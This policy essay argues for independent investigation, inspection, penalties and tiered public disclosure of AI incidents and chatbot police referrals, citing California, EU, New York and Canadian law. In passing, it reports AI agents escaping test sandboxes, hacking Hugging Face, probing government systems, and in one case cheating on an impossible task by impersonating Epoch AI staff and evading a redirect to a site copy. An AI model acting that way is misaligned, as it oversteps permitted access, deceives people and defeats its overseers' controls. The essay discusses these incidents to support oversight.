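An inspection can show that a company missed a case, but finding out why takes an investigation. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. The outsiders who studied the Hugging Face hack had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled it. Küsters mentions media reports that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to incidents like this. An investigator with legal powers could ask who gave the warning, who read it and what they did next.

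A body separate from the regulator should probably investigate incidents. In American aviation, airlines operate the planes, the FAA regulates them and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. A separate investigator can also find fault with the regulator. If OpenAI had reported its agents' escapes in May and an official had filed the report unread, that official's agency would be poorly placed to investigate what followed, because it would have to examine its own mistake.

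In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent investigation agency for AI. CSET and GovAI reached similar conclusions two years apart. Such an agency could start small, since only a few incidents a year would merit a full investigation. It would have to develop its methods as it worked, because the analysis of AI incidents is still "nascent", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

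A regulator also needs the power to order companies to fix the problems investigators find, and to verify the repairs. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July after making repairs, its agents were back on the internet a day later. A regulator with this power could have required an outside team to attack the sandbox before the restart. In urgent cases, the regulator should be able to suspend a test immediately for a few days, and the company should be able to appeal quickly to a court so that a mistaken order doesn't halt months of work.

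The regulator should also pass on the lesson to other developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, accepts the need for timely warnings to the right people. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that companies report less because they worry about exposing trade secrets. The paper suggests protecting privacy by varying the detail in a report according to its use, such as publication or a court case. The same approach could protect trade secrets, because competitors could learn which kind of flaw let an agent out without learning what the developer was training it to do.

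### Staff, facilities and money

The recent history of the small US body that tests AI models shows what a regulator would need protection from. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the government hired and fired a director within days in April. The next director resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

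A body that checks companies' reports has to be able to publish a finding that the president dislikes, even if being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, as some people think. Fixed terms for its leaders would help, along with a rule that ministers can dismiss them only for misconduct. A levy on large developers, set by statute, would keep its budget out of yearly political bargaining and prevent companies from reducing their payments after a bad audit.

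The analysis of the Hugging Face hack used roughly $400,000 of AI computing, which OpenAI paid for. Twenty-five analyses of that size would use up CAISSI's entire $10 million budget, leaving nothing for salaries.

The Institute for Security and Technology saw the same weakness in a plan for CAISSI's predecessor to test every frontier model before release. Developers could release a model anyway if the agency missed its deadline, so the requirement's force would depend on whether the agency had the staff and tools to test on time. The institute adds that there are only about five frontier labs, and that a government team might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Six inspectors at each of five developers would be 30 people, fewer than the 38 that the EU's AI Office set out to add this summer.

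Inspectors would need secure rooms and computers cut off from the internet, because the files they review would include unfixed security holes and instructions for exploiting them. They would also need enough computing power to rerun an agent and see whether it misbehaves again. Model weights should stay at the company, since keeping a copy elsewhere would give thieves another target.

### Penalties and safe harbours

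A company deciding whether to hide an incident can compare the cost of disclosing it with the fine it expects to pay. If disclosure would cost C and the chance of discovery is q, a fine deters hiding only when it exceeds C/q. For example, if disclosure would cost $20 million in lost business and the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine has to be more than $200 million. If inspections raise that chance to 50%, a fine of just over $40 million is enough. California's maximum fine of $1 million, with a 10% chance of discovery, would deter a company only if disclosure cost it less than $100,000.

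New York legislators have proposed much larger fines in a bill called RAISE Act 2.0. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that a developer would pay up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. If the fine for a missing report started on the day the report was due, a company would pay more the longer it hid an incident. The bill would also require yearly outside audits and make a senior officer certify the company's filings. An officer who has to certify a report is more likely to question it than the paralegal who wrote Cruise's reports.

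Fines of this size should not apply to honest mistakes. A company might get a warning for its first late report and a modest fine for its second. The fine for destroying logs or lying to an inspector should be far larger. Arthur Goldstuck, a technology analyst quoted by ITWeb, wants consequences "like jail time". Prison may be right for deliberate deception, but threatening staff with it for poor judgement would mostly lead them to write less down.

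Safe harbours make disclosure less risky for companies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests liability protection or "good faith" credits for firms that disclose near misses. Herbosch also wants stronger incentives for voluntary reports in the EU, where the two companies that came forward now expect formal proceedings.

EU aviation law requires some reports and invites others, removes names from them, and protects people who report honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* takes this as evidence that compulsory reporting and lenient treatment are compatible. But the law protects individual reporters, and the same protection may not work as well for a company with lawyers who can plan around it.

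An AI safe harbour should therefore protect a company only if it reports the problem before the regulator or a journalist finds out, hands over the logs, and repairs the problem. In return, the regulator would waive or reduce the fine and promise not to use the report itself as evidence against the company. The protection should not cover deliberate concealment, a repeat of the same failure, or claims by victims. Otherwise a company that expected an employee to go to the authorities could file a report first and escape punishment. GovAI recommends a pilot, which would show whether reports increase before legislators make the protection permanent.

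### Checking user referrals

The same sampling would work for user referrals, but here the files are private conversations. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want independent enforcement for chatbots in Canada but warn that an approach built mainly on reporting would raise privacy and constitutional concerns while neglecting how companies design their products. Inspections are less intrusive than a duty to report because inspectors need only a small sample and have no reason to learn anybody's name. They could work under limits such as these:

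- The company removes names and contact details before inspectors see a case.
- Inspectors start with the record of the decision and open the conversation only if they can't judge the decision without it.
- They read conversations at the company and take away only counts and general notes.
- They can't give a conversation to the police or any other agency unless it shows a present danger to someone's life.
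- A privacy commissioner can see which conversations they opened and why.

Removing names does not make a long conversation anonymous, since people tell chatbots where they work and who their spouse is. The ban on passing material to other agencies therefore matters more than the redactions. To protect privacy in published results, *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends avoiding narrative text and using categories broad enough that each contains many cases.

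Inspectors should look for false alarms as well as missed cases, because a company that referred everyone to the police would pass an audit that checked only unreported cases. Reviewing OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals from the third quarter would take about 600 hours at three hours each, so inspectors could read them all and ask the police what they found.

Judging these decisions fairly is hard when everyone knows about Tumbler Ridge. Two inspectors should assess each case separately, seeing only what the reviewer saw at the time. If they often disagree, the threshold is too vague, and the regulator should rewrite it before punishing anyone for misapplying it.

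### Objections

Some critics expect the companies to end up running the system. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that the companies whose engineering caused the crisis have largely written the regulatory response to it. The risk is real, especially since a regulator for a handful of developers would recruit from them and lose staff to them. Moran's bill also requires officials to consult developers about the reporting thresholds, which is sensible but gives developers an early say. Waiting periods before inspectors can take jobs at developers would help, and so would a separate investigator who can criticise the regulator. But companies now write the rules without any regulator, so the public would be worse off only if they gained fairly complete control of one.

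The government may struggle to hire good staff because AI companies pay far more. This is a serious problem for designing safety tests but a smaller one for checking reports. An inspector who asks why a test continued after a security alert needs persistence more than exceptional skill in machine learning. For the technical work, the regulator could hire groups like METR and Apollo Research, which already know the companies' systems, and set the terms of their work itself.

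The worry about security is harder to answer. The Indian Express' *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley* points out that governments failed to notice when OpenAI's agents tried to get information from government systems, including those of the American securities regulator. An agency that held records of every developer's unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for spies, and perhaps for AI agents. Keeping most files at the companies reduces the danger, but some would still have to go to the regulator, and companies would be much less candid if it leaked them even once.

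Compliance also costs money. AI Central argues that large labs can afford the lawyers and audits that new rules require, while smaller developers that release their models openly can't. A law can limit the burden on small developers by reserving inspections for the biggest companies. RAISE Act 2.0 would extend New York's law to developers that spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, and a company with that budget can afford a compliance department. Smaller developers might only have to file a short form after an incident. This would leave some capable open models with little oversight, but inspecting every small developer would be expensive and still wouldn't show what people do with a model after they download it.

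Reporting can also become a formality, with companies filing carefully worded reports that nobody reads. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes, citing earlier work, that collecting incident information doesn't reduce risk by itself. A regulator can guard against this by asking for short reports, replying to them, and judging its own performance by how many flaws companies fix. If it receives more reports than it can read, it should raise the threshold for reporting or hire more people.

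A company that must report what it finds can also avoid reporting by not searching, as Lior warned about user referrals. Anthropic searched its transcripts for break-outs without a clear legal duty to do so, and a new law should not give other companies' lawyers a reason to advise against such searches. A reporting duty therefore has to come with a duty to monitor. Inspectors can test the monitoring with planted cases, and fines for failing to look should be at least as high as fines for failing to report. Incidents that a company finds through its own searches should get the most generous safe harbour, even if they are months old. A company that searches hard will report more incidents than one that barely looks, so the regulator should judge companies by how well they find and fix problems, not by how many they report.

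## How much should the public be told?

A regulator with all of these powers could inspect OpenAI's police referrals, find that a third of them were mistakes, and order changes without telling the public. People would be better off but wouldn't know it, and they also wouldn't know if the regulator did its job badly.

AI companies don't seem to be getting more open voluntarily. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added companies and questions in 2025.

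### What people at risk need to know

One argument for publication is that people exposed to a danger are entitled to know about it. California's legislature accepted this argument in SB 53, which says legislation should "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks" from the most advanced systems.

The argument supports less disclosure than it first seems to. An organisation that a model has hacked, or a named person whom a user has threatened, needs a private warning straight away, and a yearly report is no use to them. Everyone else needs to know roughly how large the danger is and what the company does about it. They don't need to read anybody's messages to decide whether to let a child use a chatbot or whether to vote for tighter rules.

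Chatbot users also run the risk that the company will report them. Someone deciding whether to discuss violent thoughts with ChatGPT should be able to find out first what OpenAI would report to the police. This is the best reason to publish the reporting threshold itself.

Publishing the referral threshold would let dangerous people learn how to stay below it, although the Tumbler Ridge attacker got that sort of advice from ChatGPT without any published rule. A company can limit the damage by publishing the facts that lead to a referral, such as a named target or a weapon, and keeping secret the words and patterns that trigger its detectors. A user who avoids a referral by never mentioning a weapon also can't get much help with weapons.

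### Publicity as a check on officials

California officials said in August 2026 that the Hugging Face hack fell below the state's reporting threshold. Because the hack was already public, legislators and journalists could see how much the law left out, and about three months later the governor's advisers recommended a wider reporting duty. If OpenAI had told only the state's emergency office, officials could have decided in private that the hack fell below the threshold, and perhaps nobody else would have noticed the gap in the law.

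People who check AI companies also have reasons to go easy on them. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them, according to the news site CalMatters. Regulatory staff who hope to work for those labs one day might feel similar pressure. In Canada the worry is more about ministers. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* describes how the campaign group OpenMedia asked MPs in November to make the proposed Digital Safety Commission more independent.

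For the public to check a regulator, the regulator has to publish figures on its own work, including how many reports it received, how many cases it opened that companies had not reported, how often it disagreed with the company, and how long it took to act. Publishing companies' totals does little to help with this.

Publicity can also distort a regulator's judgement. A missed attacker is much more likely to make national news than a needless police visit, so officials who worry about headlines will tend to push companies towards more referrals. Publishing the number of false alarms alongside the number of missed cases would at least give officials a figure to cite when they resist pressure for more referrals.

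### Learning from other people's failures

The strongest support for this argument comes from 2026. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Google, for example, heard about Gemini's break-ins from its contractor only after news of the hack.

A confidential warning to the large developers might have achieved much of this, but it would not have reached the other people and businesses that run AI agents. Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were built to operate in unconstrained environments. The businesses using them would not attend a private meeting of frontier developers. Public reports also give people who disagree about policy the same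 facts, which Hoefer thinks will make AI harms easier to deal with.

Publishing a lesson doesn't guarantee that anybody applies it. The August reports on the Hugging Face hack had shown that agents given impossible tasks tend to look for ways to cheat. In October the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, recounts that the agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one.

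### What secrecy protects

Users' conversations should stay private, because none of these arguments requires publishing them. A case summary can leave out names, towns, jobs and any other details that aren't needed to understand the company's decision.

Security details usually need protection for only a limited time. In early July, an account of how OpenAI's agents escaped would have helped attackers exploit the same software, but by late August OpenAI could publish one. Instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous, so the judge who ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge chat logs allowed redactions of that material.

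Some attackers want to be famous, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker apparently did. A detailed study of her conversations might appeal to someone like her. Published summaries should therefore leave out names, quotations and methods, and focus on what the company saw and did.

Trade secrets deserve some protection. Competitors could profit from knowing how a developer trained its model, but probably not from knowing how many users it reported to the police. But a company might claim that anything embarrassing is commercially sensitive.

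Publication could also make the reports worse. An engineer who expects journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers to read an account of a near miss will write more guardedly, and aviation's confidential reporting system removes names for this sort of reason. Neely is more optimistic. Trajectory and Epoch both published accounts of their incident, and Trajectory admitted in its account that oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Neely thinks the two organisations were candid because each knew the other would publish.

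That is plausible, but Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence. Most near misses inside a company also involve no outsider who could contradict its account. It therefore makes sense to name the developer when an incident affects someone outside the company, and to omit the name when a near miss stays inside. Experts may still guess which developer was involved, but a guess is less useful to a plaintiff than a signed admission.

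### What California and the EU let the public see

Under SB 53, California's public records law does not cover incident reports, companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, or whistleblowers' reports. The California Legislature found that disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold parts of a report for a while, but the exemption covers whole reports and has no end date.

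Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must instead give the public a yearly summary with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law doesn't list any figures that the summary must contain, and it rules out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The law only requires the office to send these summaries to the legislature and the governor, although the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) says the office will publish them. They will probably become public either way, because a state website lists agencies' reports to the legislature, with a column for links, as the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* shows.

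The first summary may be almost empty because it covers only critical safety incidents, and the state doesn't consider even the Hugging Face hack to be one. A reader who saw a zero for 2026 might conclude that California's AI companies had few safety problems that year.

The July 2025 draft of the law would have required more public disclosure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it required large developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use and to disclose any limits they had placed on what outside assessors could tell the public or the government. Under the final law, developers summarise those risk assessments for the state in confidence. The law requires only a summary of how far outside assessors were involved, so readers depend on the companies and assessors to disclose voluntarily any limits on what assessors can say.

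In the EU, companies' incident reports don't go to the public either. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. The Commission could publish a summary that respected those limits, but the Act doesn't require one. So far the Commission has been cautious, and has refused even to give the date of OpenAI's report on the German wiki. Trade secrecy doesn't seem to justify withholding a date, but the Commission may have been protecting its inquiries.

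### What Bill C-34 would publish

Canada's bill would give the public more information about user referrals than either of those laws. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot company to file and then publish a digital safety plan that includes its criteria for notifying the police, the number of notifications, and which police forces it notified.

The commission would also have to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP. Under the bill, the trigger is reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill doesn't mention imminence, so the guidelines could call for more referrals than OpenAI's rule does.

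Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026) says chatbot companies will have to "be transparent in terms of their reporting thresholds". But the bill only requires a plan to describe the company's criteria "if any", so a company without criteria can apparently comply by saying that it has none. The published version of the plan can also omit technical or commercial information that the company has consistently kept confidential. OpenAI could argue that this exception covers its unpublished criteria for rating risk. Parliament should state that the exception does not apply to referral criteria.

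A bigger problem is the bill's ban on describing the circumstances of a referral. The published plan and the commission's reports can't include them, and companies can't give them to accredited researchers. The ban has no end date, so it would still apply after a public trial in which the prosecution had read the messages aloud.

The ban on disclosing the circumstances of a referral is meant to protect criminal investigations, but the bill already contains a better way to do that. It bans disclosing any other information about a referral if doing so could prejudice an investigation. Applying the same test to the circumstances would protect live cases and let the public learn from closed ones.

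As drafted, the ban applies to the plan but not to everything a company publishes, so OpenAI could still put anonymised examples of its own choosing in its planned Community Safety Report. The commission could not publish any, even though it has less reason to pick flattering cases. The commission might be freer to describe cases that a company decided not to refer, because those involve no police notification.

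Other parts of the bill promote openness. The commission's hearings are public by default, it can name companies that break the rules, and it can disclose confidential business information if it finds that doing so is in the public interest. Its yearly report must cover its inspections and compliance orders.

The rest of the bill can still be changed. MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to take up amendments in the new year. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) notes that the bill must then pass both the House and the Senate.

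### Four levels of disclosure

The arguments for openness and secrecy apply to different material, so a single rule would lead to too much or too little disclosure. The proposal below separates the material into four levels.

| Level | Contents | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and totals | The reporting threshold and yearly figures from every company | Everyone | The threshold before it takes effect; totals each year |
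| Case summaries | What happened, what the company decided and why, without names or quotations | Everyone | Within a few months, or later if the police are still investigating |
| Investigation reports | Full findings on serious incidents, including who knew what and when | Everyone | Once the company has fixed the problem, and normally within a year |
| Raw records | Conversations, agents' transcripts, staff messages and details of models | The regulator and investigators it appoints | When the regulator asks |

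The regulator, not the company, should choose the cases to summarise, and should include some random cases as well as the most serious ones.

Investigation reports need a deadline because there is nearly always a reason to wait longer. A year is generous, given that OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face hack about six weeks after the attack ended. If a company wants more time, someone independent of it should decide, and the public should at least know that a report exists. SB 53 has a sensible rule for redactions in the safety documents that companies must publish. A developer that removes something has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The same rule and deadline could apply to reports by invited assessors.

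California's advisers have proposed something like the bottom level. Under their plan, licensed auditors would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

Raw conversations need stronger protection than Bill C-34 gives them. The bill's confidentiality rule covers chats submitted to the commission only if the company has agreed with the user to keep them confidential. Canada's general privacy law would presumably still apply, but users' protection shouldn't depend on a company's terms of service.

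### The minimum table for user referrals

Every company that refers users to the police could publish the figures below once a year. The numbers are invented.

| Figure for the year | Example | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that automated systems flagged for possible violence | 400,000 | Company |
| Accounts that staff reviewed | 60,000 | Company |
| Users the company referred to the police | 800 | Company |
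| Referrals on which the police reported an outcome | 500 | Police |
| Referrals the police judged unfounded | 300 | Police |
| Users the company reviewed but did not refer, who later committed serious violence | 4 | Police and courts, checked against company records |

A company can fill in the first three rows today. OpenAI has published only the third, and only for one quarter. Its transparency page lists 620 government requests for user data other than content and 146 for content in the first half of 2026, but gives no figure for the violent users OpenAI reports on its own initiative.

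The other three rows need police cooperation. In the example, the police judged 300 referrals unfounded, which is 60% of those with known outcomes. They reported no outcome for another 300, so the unfounded share of all 800 could be anywhere from 37.5% to 75%. Without the fourth row, a reader would see 300 unfounded referrals out of 800 and assume that the other 500 were justified.

Police forces would also have to agree on what "unfounded" means. Prosecutors in Strasbourg dropped their case against the ChatGPT user arrested there, but he ended up in hospital. A force that counts only charges would call that referral unfounded, but one that counts people in danger might not. Officers could mark each referral "danger confirmed", "no danger found" or "could not tell", which would take a minute.

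The last row is the hardest to fill in without harming privacy. Police or courts should give the regulator the names of people convicted of serious violence, or of attackers who had died, and the company should search its records for them under the regulator's supervision. This avoids sending the police the names of everyone the company had reviewed and not referred, which would in effect refer all 59,200 of them. Only the total would be published, and it would be a minimum because some attackers use false names or throwaway email addresses.

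Companies would also have to revise old tables. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI reviewed the account, so a table for 2025 published in January 2026 would have shown no missed case. Updating each year's figures for at least three years would catch many cases where the attack comes long after the review.

Canada could require this table without amending Bill C-34, because the commission can make regulations that add information to the digital safety plans. With the minister's approval, it can also make arrangements with federal agencies, so it could get outcomes from the RCMP. Local police forces would need separate agreements. The bill already requires the government to review, with advice from the RCMP, how well companies' referrals work and whether to make them compulsory. That review could begin as late as three years after the provision takes effect. If the police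 start recording outcomes in the first year, the reviewers will have some evidence.
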